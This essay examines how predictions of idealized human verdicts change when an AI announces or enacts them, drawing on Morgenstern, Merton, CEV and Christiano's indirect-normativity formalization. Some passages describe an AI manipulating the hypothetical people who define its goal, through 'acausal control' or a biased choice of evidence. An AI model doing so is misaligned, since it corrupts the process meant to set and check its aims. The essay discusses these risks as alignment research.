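# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions of idealized verdicts that an AI will carry out

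## What it means for a prediction to change its own outcome

A prediction about people can change what they do. It is self-fulfilling if that change makes it true, and self-defeating if the change makes it false. Economists and sociologists have written about both kinds since the 1920s, mostly in connection with market forecasts, election polls and bank failures. Some proposals in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty. Under these proposals, a system would work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, and would then act on the answer.

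Suppose a city council must decide whether to close the city centre to private cars. Its AI forecasts how every resident would vote after reading the traffic studies, listening to the shopkeepers and thinking it over for a month. If more than half would vote for closure, the AI puts up the barriers. It forecasts 60 percent in favour, and the council publishes the figure. Some residents resent being told what they would think, and others who had not cared much start to organise against the plan. When the AI runs the forecast again, starting from the residents as they now are, it gets 45 percent. The first figure was right when the AI computed it, but publishing it made it wrong.

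A resident's idealized self is a hypothetical version of them that knows more, reasons better and has reflected longer. The extrapolated verdict is what these idealized selves would choose. It is an unusual prediction because the idealized selves will never actually vote, so no later event can show whether it was right. The closest available test is to run the extrapolation again under the conditions the verdict has brought about and check whether the answer changes.

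### Public and private predictions

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished between private and public predictions. The people a private prediction is about never learn of it, so it cannot affect them, whereas they do learn of a public prediction and may react to it. For example, a teacher makes a private prediction by writing down which pupils will pass an exam and locking the list in a drawer until the exam is over. A newspaper that prints an election poll makes a public prediction.

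*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the branch of machine learning that studies predictions which influence what they predict. In one of its everyday examples, a video site predicts that a visitor will like a certain video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling because the visitor is then more likely to click on the video and watch it. Another example is a navigation service's prediction of light traffic on a certain route, which is self-defeating when drivers switch to that route and fill it up.

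Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people respond to what they expect of others. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sorts people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. A population of hermits, such as drivers avoiding a jam, defeats forecasts, while a population of trackers, such as depositors in a bank run, fulfils them. The city in the example could contain many of both, so nobody could tell from the definition alone which way a published 60 percent would push the vote.

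Philosophers disagree about how a prediction must affect its outcome to count as self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, describes the popular account as requiring only that the way a prediction spreads makes a difference to whether it comes true. Harel objects with the example of a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors find the prediction newsworthy, without believing or disbelieving it, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. Nobody reacted to a belief that the prediction inspired, and Harel considers that reaction essential. This stricter notion fits the residents who react angrily to the published figure, but it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with a verdict that an AI carries out, since barriers in the street change people's lives whether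 or not anyone believes a forecast.

### Morgenstern's regress and Merton's bank

The pessimistic view of public prediction goes back to Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann. Morgenstern spent part of the 1920s at Harvard, where an economic service was selling forecasts, and then published a book against economic forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928). It argued that economies are too complex to show regular patterns, and that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (Morgenstern, quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). Morgenstern illustrated the second argument with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will guess. The problem gets worse with more players, as in any real economy.

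The claim rests on a regress. A forecaster who sees that people will react to the forecast can correct it for their reaction. But people will react to the corrected forecast too, so it needs another correction, and so on without end.

This argument shows that one method of searching for a correct forecast may never finish, but not that no correct forecast exists. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that one does exist for a bounded quantity whenever outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and infer from the existence of a correct forecast that the search will reach it. The philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 result to mean that the successive corrections must close in on some value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this misread their theorem.

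Morgenstern's claim also assumes that people's reactions always push the outcome away from the forecast. The best-known counterexample is a parable in Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), in which the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumour to form a queue, the queue convinces more depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. Merton, a sociologist, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false description of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He noted that astronomy has no counterpart, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He mentioned the self-defeating case only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy".

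Merton worried most that the outcome would hide the original error. The person who spread the rumour can point to the failed bank and say that the rumour was true all along. Merton's main subject was racial discrimination. White unionists excluded Black workers from their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers, which left many of those workers few ways to get a job except by breaking strikes. The unionists then took the strikebreaking as proof that they had been right.

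*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) tests whether a belief brought about its own fulfilment by asking what would have happened if people had held a different belief. If a teacher's belief that a pupil is gifted merely reflects the pupil's talent, the pupil would have earned the same marks from a teacher who thought them mediocre. If the marks would have been lower, the belief caused the difference. Biggs also loosens Merton's requirement that the belief start out false, because sometimes there is no fact beforehand that could make it false. When police treat an unruly crowd as violent and attack it, and the crowd fights back, it may be meaningless to ask whether the crowd was "really" violent before.

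Both points apply to extrapolated verdicts, and the second should worry anyone who has to specify them. There may be no settled fact about what a resident's idealized self thinks of car-free streets until somebody fixes what that self has heard. And if an AI checked its verdicts by asking people some years later whether they were content with the result, it could collect many confirmations of the kind Merton's rumour-monger had. The right question, following Biggs, is whether people would have come to endorse the opposite verdict if the AI had announced and enacted that instead.

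### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most discussed proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) presents as the goal for a very powerful AI. It starts from an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Somebody who wants to help Fred will go by what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, not by his actual request. Yudkowsky calls that deeper wish Fred's volition, and he calls working it out extrapolation.

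CEV does this for all of humanity, and for much harder questions than the one about boxes. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, and would need more agreement to steer the world towards something specific than to keep it away from something bad. Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure whose main purpose is to work out what people would want to replace it with.

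In the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky presents coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a project that is already extremely confident it can align an AI with complicated aims, and he advises against it for anyone's first attempt. One of the reasons he lists is "It involves recursion."

The 2004 paper had already run into this problem. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict whether anything people do now threatens a future they would value. But the AI's own output would be one of the main forces shaping that future, so the AI can't predict the future without predicting its own output, which depends on that same prediction. This is Morgenstern's regress, except that the forecaster also acts on the forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that he was still working out an order of evaluation that would keep this from becoming "an infinite recursion".

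The paper begins to give an answer elsewhere, though to a slightly different question. A reader had suggested giving more weight to wiser people. Yudkowsky replied that the order of evaluation cannot be circular, so one cannot define wisdom by asking what definition people would choose if they were already wiser by that same definition. But one can start with people as they are, ask what definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, use that definition to extrapolate somewhat wiser people, ask them in turn, and so on. This process can "iterate into a steady state".

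The sequence of predictions may settle down, but the paper gives no argument that it does, and it contains an example in which such a sequence never would. Yudkowsky imagines someone who would not want a banana tomorrow if they got one, but would complain indignantly if they did not get one. If an AI predicts that they will want a banana and gives them one, the prediction is false. If it predicts that they will not want one and withholds it, that prediction is false too. Revising the prediction therefore only switches it back and forth between the two answers.

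Yudkowsky calls this "muddle". In the paper's scheme, muddle reduces the weight the AI gives a wish. When muddle and unpredictability together grow too large, the AI should leave the matter pending, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess. That seems sensible once the AI has found the muddle, but it first has to find it. If the AI asked only what the person wants now, it would notice nothing wrong with the banana. It has to work out what they would want after getting the banana and also after not getting it, so it has to include the effects of its own action in the extrapolation from the start.

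### How a verdict gets back to its own source

The car-free city contained three different routes by which a verdict can affect itself, and they call for different precautions.

The idealized self may know that an AI will carry out its verdict, and knowing this could change the verdict. Someone who expects their answer to be carried out may think harder or bargain, while someone who thinks they are filling in a survey can afford to be generous, be careless, or make a point. This can happen entirely inside the extrapolation, without any real person hearing about the verdict. The problem arises in Yudkowsky's later account, in a plan to let the project's contributors veto humanity's verdict through a second extrapolation covering only themselves. If any of the extrapolated people worries about that check, the AI is to delete the worry and continue as though they did not have it, because otherwise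 the prospect of a veto could change the verdict that the veto is supposed to judge.

Real people may also hear the verdict, as with the ordinary public predictions that Morgenstern and Merton discussed. The announcement changes actual residents, and because the extrapolation starts from them, it can indirectly affect the verdict. Secrecy would prevent this, and Yudkowsky suspected in 2004 that an AI that argued with humanity or displayed its reasoning would do harm.

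Enacting a verdict changes people whether or not they are told about the prediction. Residents who have lived with quiet streets for five years may want things that nobody there wants today, and children who grew up with them will want different things again. The usual definition of a private prediction assumes that a prediction cannot affect people who don't know about it. This is true of the list in the teacher's drawer but not of a forecast that somebody acts on, as an AI does even when it enacts its verdicts in secret.

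How much this matters depends on whose wishes the verdict is supposed to express. If it is supposed to express only what today's residents would want after a month's thought, their later change of heart does not alter it. For CEV, however, Yudkowsky wanted future regret to count in advance ("if we predictably scream later, the rules change now"), so the AI must also consult the people whom enactment will produce. The later account also rejects the cruder idea of predicting what civilisation will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would itself affect the answer.

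### Four tests of a verdict

A little notation keeps these problems apart. Let p be the prediction that people have been told, and R(p) the outcome when they have been told p. R is the response function. In the city, let a forecast of an even split leave opinion alone at 60 percent in favour, and let every point that the AI announces above 50 cost one and a half points of support. Then

R(p) = 60 − 1.5 × (p − 50),

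and an announcement of 60 gives 45, as before. The numbers are invented, but the form is the one Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use to set out the results of 1954. It stretches to the other routes if p stands instead for the verdict that the idealized selves expect the AI to enact, or the one that people have been living under.

A verdict then has to face four separate questions.

- Is it accurate? It should match what the idealized selves would choose under the conditions the procedure lays down. If those conditions are that nobody hears anything, 60 percent is accurate.
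- Is it self-consistent? It should remain the verdict after it is known, so that p = R(p). Here 60 fails and 54 passes: announce 54, and support comes out at 54. The banana has no self-consistent verdict at all.
- Is it stable? After a small error, repeated prediction and reaction should lead back to it. The 54 fails. If the AI announces 55, support is 52.5; if it announces that, support is 56.25; and after that 50.6, with each miss half as large again as the one before. Had every announced point cost only half a point of support, the misses would have shrunk.
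- Is it worth carrying out?

The vocabulary differs between the older papers and the machine-learning ones. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, a model is "performatively stable" if it is optimal for the data its own use produces. This is a condition of the form p = R(p), so it is closer to self-consistency than to stability in the sense of recovering from an error.

A specification that passes the first three questions can look finished, but the last question is a separate test. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that agree with outcomes on average, however the predictions influence people, as long as the outcomes stay within a bounded range. It also constructs cases in which such predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes, and every alternative considered would have done at least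 as well once people had reacted to it. These results concern only predictive error, not whether the outcomes are good.

More than one prediction can be self-consistent, as Merton's example of a bank shows. If enough depositors believe "the bank will fail", it will, and if enough believe "the bank is sound", it stays sound. Small doubts about either prediction die away. A forecaster who cared only about being right could therefore publish either, even though predicting failure would ruin the town. Yudkowsky noticed in 2004 that CEV might likewise have several self-consistent endpoints, depending on where the programmers began, and was content to accept any of them "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". That condition is the fourth test, and reaching a steady state does not guarantee that it is met.

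## Deciding what the idealized self is told

An extrapolated verdict can be accurate only relative to some conditions, and whoever specifies the procedure has to write them down. Most of them are easy to specify for the car-free city. The idealized residents should know the traffic studies, the shopkeepers' accounts and what happened in other towns that closed their centres to cars. It is harder to decide what they should know about the AI that is consulting them.

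### Three briefings for the same residents

The council could choose among three briefings. In a *survey*, the AI gives the idealized residents the evidence and asks what should happen to the city centre, without mentioning that anyone will act on the answer. In a *ballot*, it adds that it will put up the barriers if more than half favour closure and otherwise leave the streets alone. In a *ballot with a forecast*, it also tells them what share it expects to favour closure.

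Suppose the survey finds the same 60 percent support as before, and knowing about the barriers lowers support by eight points. Suppose also that the idealized residents react to a forecast just as the real ones did, and that a forecast below 50 percent raises support at the same rate.

| Briefing | What the idealized residents know | Support for closure, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | The evidence | 60 |
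| Ballot | The evidence, and that the AI will carry out the majority's verdict | 52 |
| Ballot with a forecast | All of that, and the AI's forecast p | 52 − 1.5 × (p − 50) |

Replacing the survey with a ballot changes the question from what residents think about streets to what they will do to the people who use them. But the ballot doesn't create a loop, because "The AI will carry out whatever most of you decide" is true whatever they decide. The AI can therefore put that sentence in the briefing before it knows the answer, and it needs to run the extrapolation only once.

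To include a forecast in the briefing, the AI needs the answer before the briefing is finished. If it adds the ballot's 52 percent, support is 49 percent and the barriers stay down. If it corrects the forecast to 49, support is 53.5 percent and the barriers go up. The forecast matches the result only at 50.8 percent. That solution depends on the AI reporting a percentage. Suppose it told the residents only which side would win, and 49 percent would back closure if told it would win, but 53 percent would if told it would lose. Either announcement would then be false, as with Yudkowsky's banana.

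Yudkowsky did not sort CEV into these categories, but its questions are the kind that belong on a ballot. One of the AI's requests to humanity's idealized selves would be "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." Nobody can answer that sensibly while believing that the code will never be run. At an earlier step, the AI would ask whether Fred wants a particular desire to count towards his volition at all, and Fred can hardly answer without knowing what the volition will be used for.

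The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a related choice in the essay *Indirect decision theory*. He suggests defining the value of an action, rather than of a possible world, as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. Worlds are enormous, and judging one might require a person to think for so long that they became someone very different, whereas "actions are close to home". In the city, the two judgements could also conflict, since a resident may think the world with quiet streets is better and still object to blocking the roads on the basis of a machine's forecast of a vote.

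### Why the answer moves when it counts

The figure of eight points is invented. The next section covers experiments on how much people's choices shift when the choices have real consequences. The reasons for a shift are easier to predict than its size, and a specifier should not treat them all alike.

Responsibility makes people cautious. A resident who would tell a pollster that closure sounds fine may look much harder for what could go wrong if their answer will put the barriers up. Yudkowsky showed similar caution in an exchange with a reader who feared that CEV could coerce individuals. He granted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. He still declined to write libertarianism into the AI, because he was no longer sure of it and because humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back. He added that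 if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. A person's own moral opinion can therefore differ from the one they would have a machine enforce, without any confusion on their part.

People may also hold back out of concern for those who never agreed to the plan, such as drivers who cannot walk far or who live outside the city and have no vote. Yudkowsky guessed that most extrapolated people would accept some effects on others without their consent, though he allowed that they might "rule out the smallest touch". He also gave an example in which concern for others is a reason to intervene. An AI that followed each infant's separate extrapolated wishes might divert the infant from growing into a human being, because a six-month-old has no wish to become one. He expected most people's idealized selves to want to prevent this, even though infants cannot consent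 to the intervention. So knowing that the verdict will take effect could make residents either more or less willing to intervene.

An idealized self that knows how an AI will interpret its answer also has a reason to choose its words for their effect. A resident who wants the centre closed only at weekends, and knows that the AI recognises only yes or no, may answer no. The discussion thread *formalizing value extrapolation* considers a 2012 proposal by Christiano in which a simulated person with an unlimited computer decides what an AI should aim for. One participant suggests that the simulated people need not describe humanity's actual values, and could instead output whatever definition would cause the AI to rewrite itself into a better AI. That might be an excellent answer, but it would be an instruction to one particular machine and shouldn't be read as a statement of what people value.

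Finally, the idealized selves may refuse to decide. A participant in the same thread imagines kidnapping someone and shutting them in a box for the rest of their life to work out whether to cure Brad of cancer, and suggests they might well go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Yudkowsky made provision for refusal in CEV. If our extrapolated selves do not want our extrapolated volitions carried out, the AI replaces itself with something else we want or shuts down in an orderly way. He expected the attempt to end just as harmlessly if the AI predicted that people would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them.

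This clause works only if the idealized people know that an AI proposes to act on their wishes, or if the AI asks them about that separately. Residents who think they are answering a survey cannot object to a use of their answers that nobody has mentioned. The clause also needs careful wording, because an AI that obeyed the wish "never act on what we would want" would be acting on what they want. Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem because a shutdown ends the procedure. But a shutdown favors the status quo. In the city, it leaves the cars where they are, so opponents of closure who expect to lose the vote can gain by refusing to hold one.

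Caution and concern for others bear on whether to put up the barriers, so a verdict that leaves them out is worse. If 60 percent favoured closure in the survey but only 45 percent would vote for it in the ballot, an AI that acted on the survey would be doing something that most of the people it cites as its authority would have voted against. The case is different for a resident who answers no because of the yes-or-no format, since a better question would get a better answer. Hiding the enactment would also remove the incentive to answer strategically, but it would remove the caution too. Yudkowsky's later plan to delete any worry about the contributors' veto is a small-scale version of hiding the enactment, and it carries the same risk, since some of those worries might be justified.

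### Railton's adviser and Shope's fallacy

Philosophers met a version of this problem when they tried to define what is good for a person as what that person would want under ideal conditions. In 1978 Robert Shope named a mistake that such definitions can make the "conditional fallacy". A definition commits this fallacy when it explains a fact about the actual world by what would happen if some condition held, but the condition would change that fact. Suppose we define what is good for a resident as what the resident would want if fully informed. A fully informed resident has no use for a leaflet that explains the traffic study, so the definition implies that the leaflet is worthless to the actual resident, who has not read the study and would find the leaflet helpful.

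*Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) treats moral facts as part of the natural world and holds that a person's reasons for action depend on his ends. In Railton's account of a person's good, the idealized self acts as an adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, quotes the central passage. An ordinary person, A, becomes A+ when he is given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about his constitution, history and circumstances. We then ask A+ to set aside what he currently wants and tell us "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position. A+ has no use for the leaflet, but he would want A to read it.

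In the city's case, the idealized residents should therefore advise people who are as ignorant, busy and irritable as the real residents, and who will have to live with the result. Railton's demand for full information also favours the ballot over the survey, because A's circumstances now include an AI that will act on whatever A+ concludes.

It leaves a gap, however, because the idealized self only gives advice. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) restates the analysis as saying that X is good for A if a fully rational and informed version of A (A+) wants the actual A to desire X. The actual A must still come to desire X and then act on that desire, and can decline to do either. An AI that carries out the verdict skips both steps. A+ might want A to desire a car-free centre but not want anyone to impose one before A desires it.

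Using an adviser does not always avoid Shope's fallacy either. The blog post describes a man, A, whose strongest desire is never to lose any of his mental powers, and who would rather die than become stupider than he was before. Railton lets A+ inherit this desire. But A+ is a genius, so he says he would want to die if he found himself in A's condition. A has not declined and has no reason to want to die. The problem arises because "I" in the desire refers to A before the idealization and to A+ after it.

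The post offers two repairs. One fixes the content of the desire in advance, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A is. The other asks A+ to reason under the hypothesis that he is and always has been in A's condition, rather than to imagine falling into it. Both seem to work for this case. The same mistake could happen in an AI proposal. A participant in the thread on Christiano's proposal asked what would happen if our real values were largely selfish. The simulated people might then direct the AI to look after them instead of the living humans they came from. The two groups would still have the same values, but "me" would refer to different people. A specifier worried about this could ask for a verdict about named residents and forbid the adviser from counting its own interests.

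To avoid Shope's fallacy, a specifier can check whether making each clause of a briefing true would alter what the specifier is trying to find out. If the council wants the residents' opinion of quiet streets, telling them about the barriers would alter that opinion. If it wants their authority to act, the barriers are part of what it is asking about. The council has to decide which it wants before the check can help, and if it means to act on the answer, it should want the authority.

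### Jeffrey's test for a decision already made

Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. The reference entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains that this theory can recommend an act that indicates a good outcome but does nothing to produce it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking only the closed box is good news because it indicates that the million is there, but it has no effect on what the box contains.

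*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) says that Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to handle such cases within his own theory. Informally, an act is ratifiable if it is "optimal if chosen". You test an act by supposing that you have decided on it, revising your beliefs accordingly, and comparing going through with it against switching at the last moment. If you have decided to take only the closed box, you should expect it to hold the million, but switching to both boxes would get you $1,001,000, so the decision is not ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, you should expect the closed box to be empty, so going through with it gets you $1,000 and switching would get you nothing. Only the decision to take both boxes passes, although the people who take one box are the ones who end up rich. Passing the test therefore doesn't make a choice a good one to be stuck with,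 and self-consistency likewise doesn't make a verdict worth carrying out.

Idealized residents can apply this test without a forecast from the AI. Each resident imagines that closure has been chosen and that the barriers will go up in the morning, and then asks whether closure still seems right. Each then does the same for keeping the cars. A resident who wants closure only while it seems unlikely will find this out during the ballot, before anyone builds a barrier.

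*Back to ratificationism?* considers the rule of choosing the best ratifiable option and notes that it gives no answer when no option is ratifiable. This is a defect in the rule for a person who has to act, but the lack of an answer is useful to an AI that may leave a matter pending, because it identifies the sort of muddle that Yudkowsky wanted CEV to detect.

Ratifiability is still a narrower test than p = R(p), because Jeffrey's chooser learns something new about the world but keeps the same desires. A resident who turns against closure because a machine predicted they would like it has acquired a new desire, so they could find closure ratifiable in private and reject it on hearing the forecast.

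### Christiano's hypothetical person

Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what it should aim at, instead of a list of aims. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define one such procedure exactly. He claimed that it was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to disaster. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

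The construction has three parts. H is a mathematical model of one person's brain. One could define it by an exhaustive search for a model that fits that person's brain scans. T is an idealized computer for H to use, such as Python with unlimited memory. With T, H can build a pleasant place to live, create companions and colleagues, simulate worlds like Earth and think for as long as the question needs. U is the number that H finally outputs, and the AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

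Nobody runs this computation. The AI only reasons about what its result would be, much as people can guess that H would give torture a low score. One participant in the thread doubted that an AI could make that guess. If the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short code from which nobody can recover the data, H would be the same person and we would still know what H thinks of torture, but the AI could not work it out from the definition. The fallback was for the AI to use people's understanding of one another, or to ask them. The participant could not see what the AI would ask, since nobody can define torture formally. That doubt is weaker for present language models, which discuss torture competently without a formal definition.

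As in the survey, H is told nothing about the AI, but H would soon work out a good deal. Christiano pointed out that a person facing infinitely powerful computers would realise that they were in a hypothetical situation, and that in their place his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. Discovering the situation can therefore change the verdict. Christiano later preferred consulting people who could not tell their world from the real one, so that nobody would conclude from their surroundings that their job was to define an AI's goal.

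Wei Dai, another participant in the thread, raised a more serious problem. H is choosing a goal for the AI, so H has reason to consider how the AI would behave. H's conclusions then depend on how the AI would in fact behave, and the AI could use this by behaving in whatever way would lead H to output a definition that is easy to satisfy. Wei Dai called this "acausal control", because no signal has to pass from the AI to H. It resembles Newcomb's problem, with H as the predictor and the AI as the chooser. Someone who can be relied on to take one box finds the million inside, although their choice has no causal effect on the prediction. On reflection, Wei Dai thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

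Vladimir Nesov replied that the AI cannot control a program that takes no input from it, so the process should take no input at all and output its result blindly. He compared this to keeping a dangerous AI in a box, except that here the people are in the box and must keep the AI out. H might still choose to simulate the AI on T, but Nesov saw this as one case of a danger that H faces anyway, since H should not run any hostile AI on T.

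Christiano answered that once H is powerful enough, H does let the AI in, "because this is how you control it". U is a single number whose definition does not take the AI's actions as an input, so those actions can affect U only if H, or something H builds, works out what they are and grades them. If H never considered the AI, U would be the same whatever the AI did, and the AI would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Christiano expected the simulated people to watch the AI reasoning about them while they decided how to reward it, so each side's conclusion would depend on the other's.

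Later in the exchange, one participant distinguished two kinds of influence. The AI may affect the value of U once H has settled how to calculate it, but it must not affect the people who are settling how. In the city, the AI may affect its score on the residents' criteria, but not the criteria themselves. Another participant thought that H might come to regard this separation as a mere safety heuristic and drop it after learning enough theory to simulate the AI safely. The separation seems right to me as a design only for people who will keep to it, and H has every means of breaking it under the formalization.

 

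Blocking the AI's messages to the idealized self would not stop other parties from influencing it. The post *an argument against indirect normativity* announced a further objection that Christiano accepted as serious. The post withheld the details, but the comments discuss blackmail and unfair bargaining by outside parties. One reply was that any AI that reasons about other agents in this way needs a defence against blackmail, whether or not it gets its goals indirectly. Another was that the simulated researchers could see the danger and refuse to bargain until they understood it. Neither reply changes the fact that a process that takes no input can still think about parties who would like to influence it, which is the main difficulty.

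### Whether a blind adviser can be fully informed

Taken strictly, Nesov's rule is incompatible with CEV. Fred's idealized self learns from the AI which box holds the diamond. The idealized residents likewise depend on the AI for the traffic studies, and the AI could steer the residents without mentioning itself by picking studies likely to produce an easy verdict. Christiano avoids this dependence by giving H a computer powerful enough for H to find things out without the AI, but H could also use it to simulate the AI.

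If full information is taken just as strictly, the idealized self cannot be blind to the forecast. Railton's A+ has "complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment", and in the city that environment includes an AI with a forecast of what A+ will say. *Indirect decision theory* requires only that the process of reflection be as wise as the AI it guides, but even this weaker requirement would let the forecast in, because the AI knows it. When the AI announced only the winning side, both possible announcements were false. No idealized resident could have known a correct one, so a specification that demands full information in such a case describes a person who cannot exist.

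A workable compromise is to tell the idealized self every relevant fact that would be the same whatever the verdict. These facts include the traffic studies, conditional facts such as "if the centre closes, ambulances will take two minutes longer", the rule that the AI will carry out the majority's verdict, and how the AI reads people's answers. The forecast is left out because it fails this test. This is the same arrangement as the ballot, except that someone should also fix the selection of evidence before the extrapolation starts, using a rule that ignores the evidence's likely effect on the verdict.

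One could try to hide more from the idealized self. In the comments on the blog post about Railton, the blogger suggests that A+ could use everything he knows as facts about the world but be prevented from inferring "I know that this is so" from "this is so". Similarly, an idealized resident might know that an AI in the city carries out the verdicts of idealized residents, without knowing that they are one. They would then have no reason to bargain or tailor their wording. But they would also lose the sense of responsibility that made the ballot worth holding, and a good reasoner would probably become suspicious, as H would.

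The compromise works less well for residents who care what the others want. Someone who would accept either arrangement, provided that most of the neighbours prefer it, cannot answer properly without the forecast. The AI can ask such a resident what they would choose if 40 percent favoured closure, or 50, or 60. Nobody has to hear a true forecast to reply, and the replies of all the residents together give the response function R. The AI can then search for a forecast with p = R(p) before it announces anything. The answers may mislead the AI, because a hypothetical figure is less likely to annoy residents than one that a machine has announced about them.

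## Measuring how choices change when they will be carried out

Nobody can observe an idealized self, so nobody can measure how its answer changes when it learns that an AI will act on it. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare people who imagine a choice with people who make it for real. The imagined choice corresponds to the council's survey, and the real choice to its ballot. In that invented example, support for the car-free centre was eight points lower in the ballot. Several of the shifts measured in experiments are larger, and they are not all in the same direction.

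### What people say they would pay

Economists have the most data on this, because governments often value things that nobody sells, such as a clean river, by asking people what they would pay. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* pools 462 observations from 87 valuation studies and finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. The gap is smaller for things people buy in shops. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combines 115 comparisons from 77 studies and finds an average overstatement of 21 percent.

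The results behind these averages vary widely, and a few very large gaps pull the averages up. Other pooled estimates range from about a third too much, for the median comparison, to three times too much. Experimenters can collect real payments only for things they can deliver, such as a mug or some planted trees. They can't close a city centre for only half of a random sample, so there is least evidence about the large public decisions that an AI's verdict would settle.

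On average, though, people spend hypothetical money more freely than real money. If the council asked residents in its survey whether they would pay €50 a year for quiet streets, it should expect fewer to say yes once the bill was certain to follow. It has less reason to expect this shift if it asks only whether to close the centre and nobody will get a bill.

### Surveys that might change a policy

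A survey can influence what happens even if nobody pays on the spot. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, worked out what standard economic theory predicts about such surveys. They call a survey consequential if the respondents care about the outcome and think their answers might influence what an agency does. If either condition fails, the theory makes no prediction about their answers.

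The reasoning is short. Let q be the chance that a resident's answer takes effect, U(a) the value to them of having answer a carried out, and u the value of whatever happens otherwise. A resident who cares only about outcomes picks the answer that maximises

q × U(a) + (1 − q) × u.

The second term is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the highest U(a), whether q is 1 or 0.001. When q is 0, all answers have the same expected utility, so the resident may as well be generous, please the interviewer or choose at random. On this theory, the AI only has to convince the idealized residents that their answers have some chance of mattering.

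Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, tested the theory in a field experiment where people chose between public goods. The treatments ranged from binding payment decisions to decisions with no direct financial consequences. They concluded that surveys can elicit truthful answers if respondents see "more than a weak chance of influencing policy". This condition is stronger than the theory's, which requires only a weak chance. It also depends on what respondents believe, and people who expect a survey to influence policy may differ in other ways from people who don't.

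The model covers single yes-or-no questions and sequences of them. With three options on a single ballot, a respondent might do better by voting for a second favourite with a better chance of winning, so knowing that the answer counts would not guarantee an honest answer.

*Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* also models respondents who believe that their answers will influence the choice of policy but doubt that anyone will deliver it. A risk-neutral respondent who would pay €40 for a certain benefit but sees a 75 percent chance of getting it should state €30. A consequential survey can therefore understate how much people value something. Idealized residents who doubted that the barriers would keep cars out might likewise vote against closure, and the council would wrongly conclude that they did not care about quiet streets.

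### Choices that hardly ever count

The theory of Carson and Groves leaves out whatever people get from giving an answer, as opposed to having it carried out. A resident may feel that backing closure is the decent thing to do, even if nothing comes of it. Call the value of that V(a), so that the resident now maximises

q × U(a) + (1 − q) × u + V(a).

As q falls, an answer's effect on the outcome counts for less while V(a) keeps its full weight, so when q is small enough, V(a) determines the choice.

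Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, looked for this pattern in a laboratory experiment. Each participant decided how much of a sum of money to give to an aid organisation and sealed the decision in an envelope. Participants knew the chance that a public randomising device would send their envelope to a shredder, in which case nobody, including the experimenters, would ever learn what they had decided. Chen and Schonger prove that this chance should matter only to people who care about both consequences and doing their duty, not to people who care about just one of them.

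People gave 50 percent more as the decision became more hypothetical. In an online version, which allowed larger samples and much lower chances that a decision would count, they gave 33 percent more. The experimenters could see every decision online, so some people may have given to look good. People might also have aimed for a fixed expected donation, giving more to make up for the chance that their envelope would be shredded. To check this, Chen and Schonger ran a version in which the aid organisation received the whole sum whenever a decision did not count. People with such a target should have given less as the chance of counting fell, but they did not.

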